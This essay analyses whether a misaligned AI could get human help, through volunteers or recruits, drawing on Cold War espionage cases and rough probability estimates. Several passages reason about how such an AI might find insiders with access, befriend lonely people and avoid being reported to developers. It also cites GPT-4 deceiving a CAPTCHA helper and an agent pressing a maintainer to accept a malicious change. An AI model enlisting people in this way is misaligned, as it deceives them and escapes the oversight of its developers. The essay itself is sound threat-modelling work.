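# Whether volunteers would have the access and competence a misaligned AI needs

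## Volunteers, recruits and the help a misaligned AI might want

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. If it needed people to do things for it, enough of them might volunteer, or it might have to choose particular individuals and win them over. There is little direct evidence about which is more likely, so the argument relies on an analogy with espionage, a much older practice that depends on secret helpers.

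### What a misaligned AI is and why it might want help

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. They add that a misaligned system can still be under control if the safety measures around it are good enough.

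An AI system could learn the wrong goal in training without anyone writing it in. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes several ways this could happen. Developers train models partly by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer, and raters make mistakes. If raters keep making the same mistakes, a model may learn to be convincing because that earns more reward than being right. A model may also learn to pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. In one toy experiment the paper cites, a program earned reward for opening boxes and needed a key for each box. There were more boxes than keys in training. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the program kept competently collecting keys, even though most of them were now useless.

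Ngo and colleagues define goals behaviourally, so a system has a goal if it consistently picks actions by predicting whether they lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Saying that the system "wants" help means only that its plans would go better with help. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis gives a general reason to think they might. It holds that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. These include gaining resources and getting others to do what the system wants, by manipulating them or forming coalitions with them.

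*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, also lists persuasion among the capabilities it links to loss of control. Loss of control here means scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The review adds that such a system would need a setting in which it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm. One way to gain them is through people, who have hands, credentials and legal authority that software lacks.

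People still dispute how likely any of this is. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including persuasion, and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade measures the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and it covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to the latest ones. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level required. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopted that judgement in August and noted that people might also cause a loss of control deliberately, by releasing highly autonomous systems.

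The disagreement over volunteers concerns people who know, at least roughly, what they are helping, so it does not cover people who are deceived into helping. Ngo and colleagues recount one such case, in which an early version of GPT-4 told a person that it had a visual impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The helper apparently believed they were doing a favour for somebody with poor eyesight.

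### Three kinds of help

The access and competence a helper needs depend on the job, and the simplest way to sort the jobs is by how many people could do them.

*Common tasks* are those that almost anyone can do, such as carrying a parcel. A market for them already exists. On the website RentAHuman, which advertises more than 787,000 profiles, AI agents can hire people to inspect a shopfront or collect a package. If one person refuses, another can do the task equally well.

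*Skilled tasks*, such as running laboratory equipment, need training. A hospital technician who operates a blood analyser has learned to use it properly and to notice when a reading looks wrong. Fewer people can do these tasks, and a beginner cannot learn them in an afternoon, but the skill belongs to the person and plenty of others have it too.

*Acts tied to a post* are open only to whoever holds a certain position. The standard example is approving a change to a protected system. Anyone may propose a change to an open-source program, but only the project's maintainers can accept it. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent that AISI was testing in July 2026 tried to get a malicious change into a public project and pressed a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The agent was trying to finish a security exercise that AISI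 had set it, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, so it was hardly pursuing long-term goals of its own. A person on RentAHuman could have approved the change only if they were also a maintainer of the project.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. The technician could use the same skills elsewhere, but has permission to use this hospital's analyser on a Sunday night only because of the job.

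### How an intelligence service finds a source

An intelligence service decides what it wants to know, then looks for a person who can help. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, divides this work into six steps. Officers first spot people who might meet a need that analysts or policymakers have identified. They then assess whether each candidate has the "placement and access" to meet it, along with the candidate's motives and general suitability. Next, they develop a relationship with the candidate. An officer then recruits the candidate by asking them to become a source, someone who secretly gives the service information or help. After that, a handler, the officer in charge of the source, trains and directs them. Finally, the handler passes the source to a colleague or ends the contact.

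During the Second World War, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American predecessor of the CIA, was already telling recruiters to consider which types of people they needed before approaching anyone. The types listed in its instruction sheet, which Burkett reproduces, include couriers, specialists and insiders, and these roughly match the three kinds of help above.

Shulsky and Schmitt (2002), in *Human Intelligence Collection*, write that intelligence services generally regard recruited sources as more reliable than volunteers, because an officer has had time to study their character. They add that recruits have useful access because the service chose them for it. But searching for recruits is slow and laborious, and even the best-studied candidate may refuse.

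A walk-in is a volunteer who approaches a foreign intelligence service, typically at an embassy, before the service has spotted or assessed them. Fritz Kolbe, an official in the German foreign ministry, had excellent access from the start but had trouble getting anyone to believe him. In August 1943 he travelled to Switzerland with nearly two hundred documents from the ministry's files. The British embassy in Bern turned him away as a possible plant. The Americans were also cautious, but they worked with him, and on later trips he brought them more than 1,500 secret documents.

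A person who answers an open call, a public request for helpers that anyone may take up, falls between a walk-in and a recruit. The caller makes the first move but does not choose whom it reaches, so it has to do all its selecting among the people who respond, whereas a targeted recruiter selects people before approaching them. Something similar happened by accident to Allen Dulles, the American intelligence chief in Switzerland who took Kolbe on. After a leading Swiss journal described him as President Roosevelt's secret envoy, informants flocked to him. Dulles later wrote that some were cranks and some were "exceedingly valuable".

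Whether a person is a volunteer or a recruit depends on who made the first move, not on whether they were paid. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer facing bankruptcy, volunteered in 1985 by walking into the Soviet embassy in Washington to sell information for $50,000. The Soviets and then the Russians eventually paid him an estimated $2.7 million. Burkett mentions a long list of other volunteers who said they did it because they needed money. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby in his Cambridge days, and he spied from inside British intelligence for decades without pay.

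Volunteers may also need persuading to keep helping. Ames meant to sell secrets only once, but Victor Cherkashin, the KGB officer who received him, worked to earn his trust, and Ames went on spying for nine years. If a misaligned AI needed lasting help rather than a single favour, it might have to work hard to win over even people who had come to it.

### Willingness, access and competence

A useful helper needs willingness, access and competence. Volunteers are willing by definition, but they may lack the other two. Willingness is readiness to help, whatever the motive. Access is the ability to reach information, systems or decisions that are closed to others, through a job, a credential or a relationship. Competence is the skill, judgement and reliability to carry out a task without failing or being caught.

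A person can have willingness, access or competence without having the others. The maintainer in the AISI incident had access but was unwilling to help. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, émigrés from Eastern Europe sold Western services reports that supposedly came from well-placed friends at home. They were willing, and clever enough to make the reports convincing, but many had no access and were embellishing published material. Shulsky and Schmitt say such businesses were known in the trade as "paper mills". Any volunteer who lacks access has a strong reason to claim it, as these émigrés did.

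Ames had ample access but was careless with the money he made from it. On a salary of under $70,000 he bought a house for more than $500,000 in cash, and his open spending helped to expose him. That took years, though, which suggests that a long-term source with patchy competence can go undetected for some time. According to the OSS sheet, however, one bad recruit endangers the whole organisation.

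People can also gain access after they agree to help. Philby and his fellow Cambridge recruits had no government secrets to pass on as young men, but later rose into posts that gave them some. Eli Cohen, an Egyptian-born immigrant who volunteered to Israeli intelligence, had no way into Syria's ruling circles until the Mossad sent him to Buenos Aires in 1961 to build a cover as an Arab businessman. He reached Damascus the next year and reported from there for three years, until Syria caught and executed him. A volunteer without access can therefore still become useful, but somebody has to be able to wait for that access, and in Cohen's case an experienced intelligence service arranged it.

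Whether willingness, access or competence is scarce depends on the kind of help. Nearly everyone has the access and competence for a common task, so only willingness matters. Far fewer people can do a task that requires a particular job. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand would knowingly help a misaligned AI. Among a million people who can carry a parcel, about a thousand would help. Among twenty employees who can approve changes to one protected system, the expected number is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02, or roughly a one in fifty chance of finding anybody. If any of five hundred organisations with twenty such employees each would serve equally well, the expected number rises to ten.

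The calculation assumes that people with access are as likely to be willing as everyone else. They might be less likely, because employers vet them and they have careers to lose, or more likely, if they work with AI systems every day and grow attached to them. Much of the disagreement about volunteers is over what share of people with access would be willing, and whether the AI needs a particular system or any system of a certain type.

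### Where the comparison with espionage holds and where it may fail

Espionage is a useful comparison because it poses the same basic problem. An outside party needs something that only certain insiders can give, the helper risks a job or prison, and at first neither side can check the other. Shulsky and Schmitt call walk-ins, who volunteer to spy without being recruited, inherently suspect because their own government may have sent them. A misaligned AI would have similar reason to doubt an eager stranger, who could be a researcher running a test.

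Spies mostly pass on information, but a misaligned AI might need somebody to build, carry or approve something. The record of espionage is therefore a better guide to insiders than to couriers or technicians.

The clearest difference is scale. A human officer can cultivate only a few people at a time, which is much of why recruitment is so laborious. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a proposal from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, forecasts that AI will manage hundreds of relationship-building conversations at once, though the group has not measured this. If so, the labor that makes intelligence services value volunteers would matter much less to an AI, which could approach many people it had chosen even if it lost most of them. The proposal also leaves a significant part of the work, the psychology of the relationship between source and handler, to human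 officers.

An AI, however, has no embassy. Embassies serve as what Shulsky and Schmitt call "mailboxes" because people generally understand that someone inside can deal with a secret offer. Anyone can write to a chatbot, but the message usually passes through the developer's service, so a misaligned AI's closest equivalent to a mailbox may belong to the people it would be working against.

A misaligned AI also has no state behind it. The OSS told recruiters to give the impression of a powerful, well-organised body from the start, because "prestige counts heavily". It is hard to judge how much this matters, since some sources care more about the handler than the government. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running*, the former CIA officer Marc Polymeropoulos recalls a source telling him "really I am spying for you, not the US government". Ngo and colleagues point out that many users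 already feel romantic attachment to chatbots such as Replika, but it is unclear whether anyone would risk prison for that kind of attachment.

Making credible promises is probably the harder obstacle. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States in the early 1960s, worked on the understanding that they would take care of him if he ever moved to the West. He never moved, because the Soviets caught and executed him, but the CIA provided for his family, partly by steering to them most of the profits from a book based on his life. Only an institution that outlasts the people in it can keep a promise like that. A misaligned AI has no proven way to do so, and its developer might shut it down or retrain it first. In the other direction, *notes on cooperating with unaligned ais*, which discusses deals between people and such systems, raises the worry that AI companies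 cannot come close to guaranteeing long-term promises to their models. Small errands require less trust, since payments on RentAHuman sit in escrow and the person who collects the package need not trust whoever posted the job. But escrow cannot get a source out of the country or look after a family for twenty years.

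## The view that volunteers would make recruitment unnecessary

Some people expect that a misaligned AI would never have to recruit anyone, because enough useful people would offer to help it. They give four independent arguments, based on the record of Cold War spies, the huge number of people who use AI, the danger of approaching a stranger first, and the variety of reasons people might have for helping.

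### Spies who offered themselves

Several of the most damaging spies of the Cold War were volunteers. John Walker, who handled cipher material in the US Navy, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 while the FBI had it under surveillance. He brought key cards for the KW-7, a cipher machine the navy used to communicate with its ballistic missile submarines, and talked for two hours with Boris Solomatin, the KGB's station chief. He kept spying until his arrest in May 1985, and his network came to include a friend and three relatives. In *Top Ten Spies of the Cold War* (Strand Magazine, 2016), the intelligence historian Nigel West calls him arguably the most damaging spy in American history because he exposed the submarines that carried much of NATO's nuclear deterrent.

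Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to escape bankruptcy, had a job that made volunteering easy. He had official permission to contact Soviet embassy officials because he was helping another CIA office assess them as possible sources. According to Fandom's wiki article *Aldrich Ames*, he made his offer in April 1985 with information he thought was almost worthless but would show he was an insider. He later gave the Soviets the identities of people secretly working for the CIA and the FBI. ClearanceJobs' *Lessons from Aldrich Ames* (2022) reports that most of them were executed and some went to prison. Ames went uncaught for nine years, although the CIA's inspector general later found that he had left classified files on a subway train and carried secret documents out of the office in shopping bags.

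Robert Hanssen was a supervisory special agent in the FBI. *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, dates his intermittent spying from November 1979, three years after he joined, to his arrest in February 2001, two months before he would have had to retire. He volunteered to the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, and then in 1985 to the KGB, in an anonymous letter. The review found that he had betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom the Soviets executed. It also judged him a "mediocre agent" with strong technical skills. CBS News reported that his supervisors watched him so little that he counted KGB cash at his desk.

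All three men appear in West's top ten, and West writes that all but two of the spies on his list were walk-ins. That proportion is only a rough guide. West ranks intelligence officers by the cases they ran, and his ten officers ran eleven sources between them. He also writes that the walk-ins walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, which cannot be true of the Soviet and Polish officials on the list who spied for Western countries. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet aeronautical engineer, for example, approached a CIA officer in Moscow. West does not name his two exceptions, though one must be Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer in London who was having an affair with his secretary when a British officer used some leverage to win him over. Even so, the list is good evidence that first-rate sources often come forward without anyone looking for them.

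### A small share of a billion users

More than a billion people now use AI. If one in a million of them would knowingly help a misaligned system, that is at least a thousand people, and even one in a hundred million would be at least ten. Someone who wanted to volunteer as a spy during the Cold War had to find an embassy and get inside. A chatbot user is already talking to the system, so even someone with only a mild wish to help might offer.

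The share of users willing to help is a guess, and multiplying it by a billion overstates the number of volunteers, because those users are spread over many systems and most would never talk to the misaligned one. The argument works best for a popular chatbot, but most of its users have no unusual access to anything. A system that a developer uses only internally might talk to a few hundred people, nearly all of them insiders, but at a rate of one in a million, that group would almost certainly include no volunteers.

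For some purposes one person may be enough. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security and advanced AI, a single individual could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. People have already tried something similar with ChaosGPT, an AI agent instructed to cause harm, which achieved nothing. In such a case the person who releases the agent is still a volunteer, but supplies the goal as well as the help. That is slightly different from a system picking up its own goals in training and then finding a supporter.

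The same paper describes a released system that hacks robots and uses them for physical work. If that became possible, an AI would need people for fewer jobs, and a small number of volunteers could do a larger share of them. The AI would also have less need for recruits, so access to robots strengthens the claim that it could avoid recruiting but doesn't show that volunteers would be useful.

### Who takes the first risk

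A recruiter has to reveal something before knowing how the other person will react. The maintainer in the AISI incident refused, and AISI wrote up the attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten people would report an approach from an AI. If the AI approached twenty people, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

A volunteer, rather than the recruiter, takes the first risk. Walker did so by going into a building that the FBI was watching, and Hanssen reduced his own risk by leaving his name off the letter. In both cases the KGB could wait to see what they offered. Avoiding the first approach ought to matter even more to an AI, because a developer that learns of one improper approach might retrain the system or shut down every copy, whereas a government can replace a spy who gets expelled.

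The side that receives an offer still has to decide whether it is genuine. When Tolkachev volunteered, the CIA's officers in Moscow knew that he might be a "dangle", a false volunteer sent by the KGB to find out which embassy staff worked for the CIA. They took the risk, and he gave them aircraft secrets for seven years. Solomatin had an easier decision. According to West's Strand Magazine article, Walker's key cards convinced him that the offer was genuine, because no American service would give away working submarine ciphers just to plant a spy.

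A volunteer with real access can sometimes prove it at once, which considerably strengthens the case for volunteers. Whether such proof would work on an AI is less clear. Researchers often test AI systems in simulated workplaces, where a convincing secret is easy to invent. The KGB could try out a cipher card on intercepted American signals, but an AI that sees only what its users show it may have no independent way to check a secret.

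### People who share its aims and people attached to it

Ames spied for money, but a misaligned AI might attract people who wanted nothing from it. Those who make this argument distinguish between people who agree with the AI's goals and people who care about the AI itself, though the same person can be both. Someone in the first group might help because they think an AI would govern more fairly than politicians do. Someone in the second might have no opinion about the AI's plans, or even dislike them, and help anyway out of loyalty to a companion.

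The distinction between agreeing with an AI and being attached to it matters because a misaligned AI's goal might be very strange. Hardly anyone would share the goal of the program that went on collecting keys it no longer needed. If a far more capable system ended up with a goal like that, few people would agree with it, but some could still be attached to it. Attachment does not depend on the AI's goal, so it is potentially a larger source of help than agreement.

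Some users of companion chatbots such as Replika are already attached to them, though perhaps not enough to risk prison for them. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* quotes one user who claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships".

Attachment also makes it harder to tell volunteers from recruits. Some people who make this argument expect an AI to pick out lonely people who could be useful to it and befriend them. That would be targeted recruitment, even if the person eventually offered to help and felt that the idea was their own. Attachment supports the case for volunteers only where it develops through ordinary use, without the AI targeting anyone.

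The British paper also bears on people who share an AI's aims. It notes that some people regard highly advanced AI systems as the "natural successors to humanity", and it points to a talk by the computer scientist Rich Sutton and to effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of developing technology as fast as possible. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* summarised this as a warning about "AI sympathizers", which is Gizmodo's own phrase. The paper includes these people among those who might deliberately instruct an AI to reduce human control, but it does not estimate how many there are or what they could access.

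Some of them are prominent. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) quotes Sutton, whom it describes as Google DeepMind's first adviser, as telling a conference in Shanghai that people should "give them every advantage" and eventually bow out. It also quotes an account of an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page asked why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans. Both men were speaking openly about the long-run future, and neither proposed to help an AI in secret.

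Park and Tegmark use a simple model to show why people with such views are hard to win back. Someone who joins a united effort to stop AI from replacing people gains (q₁ − q₀)B − c, where q₀ and q₁ are the effort's chances of success without and with greater unity, B is the value of its success to that person, and c is the cost of joining. Most people have a positive B, so they will join if c is low enough. A person who would rather see AI take over, whom Park and Tegmark call a "collaborationist", has a negative B and would refuse even if c were zero. However, the model predicts only that such people will not resist, and becoming a source takes more than that.

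More recent reports suggest that this outlook has spread, or at least that journalists are paying it more attention. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which David A. Price called such technology figures "cheerful apocalyptics". Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists". By her definition, they think it is wrong even to align AI systems with human values, which would make them natural supporters of a misaligned one.

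Not everyone who looks forward to a posthuman future should be counted as a volunteer. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, notes that many people who want posthumans to replace our species reject AI successionism. They want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, created with the help of an aligned AI. A misaligned AI would threaten that plan, so they have a strong reason to oppose it.

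### Why a poor average might not matter

The best version of the view is that most volunteers would be useless, but an AI needs only the right few and can ignore the rest. If one volunteer in a thousand held a post like Hanssen's, five thousand volunteers would include about five such people. An intelligence service would need a large staff to sort through that many offers, but an AI could talk to the volunteers itself. So the AI would get what it needed even if the average volunteer were far worse than the average recruit.

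This argument works only if bad volunteers do the AI very little harm. The AI has to answer volunteers to find out which are useful, and anyone it answers has a conversation to show to a journalist or the developer. The wartime American warning that one bad recruit endangers the whole organisation applies equally to a bad volunteer. Offers that come with proof, as Walker's did, would avoid this problem. If most offers come without it, the average quality of volunteers still matters, because the AI has to answer the poor ones to find the good ones.

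An obvious objection to the precedent is that West chose his walk-ins from cases that had succeeded, so his list would be full of impressive volunteers even if nearly all volunteers were hopeless. Defenders of the view can accept this, because they need to show only that volunteers as good as Walker exist, and a single real case is enough for that.

That is a fair answer to the objection, but the cases show only that an excellent volunteer can turn up. They do not establish how often this happens or whether one will turn up when needed, which the view depends on. Walker, Hanssen and Ames made their first offers in 1967, 1979 and 1985, and the Soviet Union could not have arranged for any of them to come sooner. It wanted almost anything it could learn about a rival over several decades, so it could wait, whereas an AI that expected its developer to retrain it next month could not.

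The handlers mattered too. West ranks intelligence officers because somebody had to recognise these volunteers as genuine and then gain their confidence. The Walker case also involved recruitment, because Walker needed other people for his network. A volunteer who brings in friends and relatives spares the AI from approaching them, and they are more likely to trust him than to trust a machine. But if the AI depends on a volunteer to do this, recruitment is still necessary, even though a human does it.

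### What the view assumes about access

When Walker, Ames and Hanssen offered to help Soviet intelligence, they already had access to information it badly wanted. Volunteers would make recruitment unnecessary for a misaligned AI only if some of them were as well placed. That is much more likely if the people who build and run AI systems are more willing to help than the general public is.

There are hints that people with the necessary access might volunteer. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who was building AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected a superintelligent AI to rule over humanity permanently and saw no alternative. She adds that many people in San Francisco see giving up control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. However, her evidence comes from conversations over three weeks in the city, and the man told her that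 it was "not my preferred outcome". He sounded resigned to it, and a person can be resigned to something without helping to bring it about. Someone who would trust a benevolent AI might also be quick to raise the alarm about one that seemed to be pursuing its own goals.

Even the claim that one individual could cause a loss of control depends on access, since that individual must first have a capable AI agent without safeguards. If only developers have the most capable systems, only their staff or someone who steals from them could release one. If models that anyone can download become capable enough, a great many people could do it, and the argument from numbers becomes much stronger. *The third option in alignment*, a forum post, imagines a group that hands all control to an AI for ideological reasons, and its author thinks this could never happen democratically. A group that acted without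 public consent would already need to control the relevant systems.

An intelligence service that relies on volunteers is also limited to the access they have. West remarks that Ames and Hanssen, for all the harm they did, had access to little beyond the closed world of intelligence. Tolkachev had access to the radar and electronics of the latest Soviet fighters, but would have been no use to a service that wanted the names of spies. A misaligned AI that relied on volunteers would likewise have to fit its plans to the access they had.

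## The view that the people who volunteer are rarely the people with access

Other people doubt that volunteers would give a misaligned AI much useful access. They accept that a great many people might offer to help, but they argue that very few people hold any given post, so even a large group of volunteers from the general public would probably not include one of them.

### Why nearly every known spy had access

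Walker, Ames and Hanssen all had something valuable to sell when they volunteered, but a person with nothing to sell rarely gets called a spy. If he walks into an embassy, the staff usually send him away, and no prosecutor or historian takes an interest in him. Because of this selection effect, the record of spies would consist almost entirely of people with access even if most volunteers had none.

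Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, built a database of 139 Americans whom the government had officially charged with spying during the Cold War or soon after it. Since 1976, the FBI had met and arrested at least 16 of them after they telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets. Even those who failed tended to have something to hand over. Daniel Richardson, a tank instructor whom the army had demoted to managing a tool room because he was always late, still brought a training manual and some circuitry from an M-1 tank. But the database would not include someone without secrets who called the embassy just to say that he admired the Soviet Union, because he would have committed no crime.

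The best source on volunteers who never reach such a database is Ivan Serov, who took charge of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, in 1958. In *Work With Walk-ins*, a secret lecture for his officers that the CIA later declassified, Serov (1962) said that most of the visitors who regularly came to Soviet embassies professing sympathy brought "inventions" or documents that turned out to be worthless. Many of the inventors knew little about their own inventions, and some visitors were unemployed and desperate for any living. In Paris in 1958, a man who said he was an American lieutenant sold GRU officers a typing exercise that looked like reports on US units in West Germany. Greek merchants and students offered their services in Vienna that year, and one of them said he had no special access but had a brother who was a sergeant at an American base.

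Serov gave no figures, and he thought some of these visitors were working for Western counterintelligence, so his "majority" may overstate how many genuine volunteers were useless. The record can also omit volunteers who had access. Serov complained that until recently his officers had usually assumed every offer was a trap and refused it. In 1959, Soviet officials in Vienna turned away a man who said he had plans of American bases in Spain, without ever looking at them. Even so, there would have to be a great many people like him to match the number of inventors and swindlers.

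An AI's volunteers would probably be a less select group than the embassy's visitors. Going to a Soviet embassy took some effort and courage, but a chatbot user only has to type, so the offer shows less about the person making it.

*The Quality of Terror* (Bueno De Mesquita, 2005) describes a similar gap between volunteers and members, using an economic model of a terrorist organisation that screens volunteers for quality. In the model, people with low ability or little education are the most likely to volunteer, which makes sense if they have less to give up. The organisation picks the best of them, so its actual operatives are neither poor nor badly educated. Studying only the operatives would therefore give a misleading picture of who volunteered.

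This is a model, not a survey of volunteers, and in one respect it supports the opposing view, since it shows how a group can end up with good members even when most volunteers lack the ability it wants. But that works because some volunteers do have the ability. Screening cannot find someone who holds a particular post if nobody in that post has volunteered.

### How many volunteers would hold a given post

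Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a billion people use AI and that one in 100,000 of them would knowingly help a misaligned system. That would give it 10,000 volunteers.

The rate is invented, but it is close to one estimated from real spy cases. Taylor and Snow put the share of people with access to classified information who ever betray it at below 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. They based this on about 30 people charged during the 1980s, when some three million Americans held security clearances. The true rate must be higher, because this one counts only known cases. The appendix to their article lists more than sixty people whose spying ended in the 1980s, which would roughly double the rate. The estimate also leaves out people who were willing to spy but never did, and it includes people who were recruited as well as those who volunteered.

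Suppose the AI needs one of the 500 people who hold a certain post. If they are as willing as everyone else, at one in 100,000, the expected number of willing holders is 500 × 0.00001 = 0.005, so the chance of finding even one is about one in 200. Having 10,000 volunteers among all users does not change this, because only one user in two million holds the post.

If the holders are 100 times as willing as the public, one in a thousand of them would help. The expected number of helpers rises to 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. In general, suppose N people could do the task, a fraction w of the public would help, and those N people are k times as willing as the public. The expected number of helpers is then N × w × k, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − wk)ᴺ.

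| Who could do the task | Number of people | Willingness relative to the public | Expected number willing | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with a fairly common skill | 5,000,000 | The same | 50 | Almost 100% |
| Holders of one post | 500 | One tenth | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| Holders of one post | 500 | The same | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Holders of one post | 500 | 100 times | 0.5 | 39% |
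| Holders of one post | 500 | 600 times | 3 | 95% |

Plenty of volunteers would have common skills. Some of the fifty would live in the wrong place or exaggerate what they could do, as Serov's inventors did, but the AI could lose most of them and still have someone able to help. Whether it could find a volunteer in a rare post depends on k, which measures how closely willingness and access go together.

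People who expect volunteers to be enough implicitly assume a very large k. Their best argument is that one volunteer in a thousand might hold a post like Hanssen's, which would mean ten people among 10,000 volunteers. If only 500 people held such posts, 2 per cent of them would have volunteered, so people in those posts would be 2,000 times as willing to volunteer as the public.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which is probably wrong. If a whole department is angry about the same thing, several of its members may become willing together. For the same expected number of willing people, this clustering lowers the chance that there are any at all, because they are concentrated in fewer places.

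Taylor and Snow's rate covers a decade. If willing holders appear steadily, the expected number is 0.5 in ten years but only about 0.004 in any one month. The AI's chances are much better if many posts would serve equally well. With 100,000 suitable holders instead of 500, the expected number over the decade would be one even if the holders were no more willing than the public.

### Whether people with access are more willing or less

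There are good reasons to think that people with access are less willing to volunteer than the public. The simplest is that employers vet people for sensitive posts and try to reject anyone who seems likely to betray them.

But vetting works best against the kind of traitor the employer expects. Taylor and Snow pass on a reviewer's suggestion that the CIA may have found it hard to spot people like Ames while looking for people like Philby. An AI company that checks its staff for foreign connections might similarly overlook someone loyal to the AI.

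People in good posts also have more to lose. Burkett notes that even a spy who avoids prison will almost certainly lose his job and reputation, and possibly his family and friends. He also describes a "free rider dilemma", in which people who want a cause to succeed can leave the risks to others. This would be a problem for an AI with a large following. An engineer who wanted it to win, and who believed that thousands of others were ready to help, could reasonably keep his job and leave the work to them, perhaps without knowing that none of them had his access.

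Pay probably matters too. Money was the main motive for 55.4 per cent of the people in Taylor and Snow's database, and 71 per cent of the enlisted personnel had no other motive. Until the early 1980s, low-ranking soldiers and sailors earned very little, and many of those in the database were trying to pay off debts. Well-paid staff would presumably be harder to tempt, although Ames got into serious debt on a respectable salary.

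An AI that couldn't pay people would have to rely on those who helped from conviction, and few Americans with access to secrets have spied for that reason. Taylor and Snow found only six people who had started spying for ideological reasons since 1980. That is one in 500,000 of the three million people with clearances, over about fifteen years. The comparison is rough because people came and went from those jobs. A newer cause might also attract more people, since communism was losing its appeal at the time.

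Loyalty can also hold back people who are otherwise willing. In *Contracting for Counterintelligence*, a study of KGB informers, Harrison (2019) cites evidence from East Germany that even the most willing informers sometimes balked at reporting on their families. Colleagues are not family, but many people would still find it harder to deceive them than to support an AI in the abstract.

The best reason to expect the opposite is that people choose their jobs. Someone who is fascinated by AI, or hopes it will eventually replace humanity, has an obvious reason to build it. This effect could be large. Suppose one user in a thousand works in AI, but one in ten of those who would help a misaligned system does. AI workers would then be 100 times as willing to help as the average user, which is the value of k that gave a 39 per cent chance. The one-in-ten figure is also made up, and what staff at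 AI companies think is a separate question. People who work with these systems every day may also be less sentimental about them, or more worried about what they might do.

Resentment may also make people willing to help, and it develops inside institutions. An employee might want revenge on an AI company for passing him over for promotion, while a stranger would have no such motive. Taylor and Snow found no disgruntled spies in the 1940s and virtually none in the 1950s, and they connect the later rise with the growth of the military and the defence industry. Still, disgruntlement was the main motive in only 2.9 per cent of their cases, or about four people, though it was a secondary motive for others.

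Whatever makes people resentful often takes away their access too. Richardson became angry after losing his post as an instructor. Allen Davies left the Air Force because of poor performance and tried to sell secrets to the Soviets two years later. Edwin Moore was bitter that the CIA had not promoted him, but he had also left by the time he tried to sell ten boxes of its documents. These men could offer only what they had kept or remembered, which might be enough for a buyer of secrets but would not help an AI that needed someone who could still approve an action.

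There are exceptions. William Kampiles was a junior CIA employee who had failed to become an officer running sources, but he happened to work near an extremely important document. It was a manual for the KH-11, a spy satellite whose capabilities the Soviets did not know about. Someone had left it on a filing cabinet, and Kampiles stole it and sold it to the Soviets for $3,000.

Resentment seems to play a smaller part in workplace misconduct than one might expect. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports on roughly 1,100 insiders who abused their access, and only 4.6 per cent of them showed signs of being disgruntled. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14 per cent. Most of the rest were not volunteering to help anybody, because nearly four in five of all the insiders had no outside partner. Among the 238 who worked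 with an outsider, about two-thirds had been recruited, assuming that all the recruited insiders belong to that group. The data cover only people who abused their access, so they cannot show how willing the rest of the staff were.

None of this determines k. Self-selection could plausibly make it much larger than one in AI companies, while vetting and fear of loss tend to lower it. There is much less reason to expect a large k in a bank or a power company, where people do not usually take a job because they love AI.

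### Why intelligence services start from the post

Intelligence services usually start recruitment from what they need, and they treat volunteers in much the same way. Serov told his officers to find out first what any visitor could provide, and to ask about his motives only gradually afterwards. If he could not provide much, they were to tell him at once that the embassy did not do that sort of thing.

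In two of Serov's cases, sincere volunteers were of little use to the GRU because they had no access or were about to lose it. In late 1961, a 22-year-old came to a Soviet embassy in Scandinavia because he supported Soviet policy. He brought photographs of NATO airfields, and later a secret text on missile training that he had taken from an officer's safe. The officer who met him thought him genuine, careful and honest about what he did not know. But headquarters decided to drop him because his employer was about to send him for a year to another city, where he could get nothing the GRU wanted. In the second case, an American soldier made a special trip to a Soviet embassy in Latin America because he did not want to fight another war. The GRU confirmed his story and met him again in Europe, but Serov called the operation "a waste of effort" because the soldier had no access to secret material.

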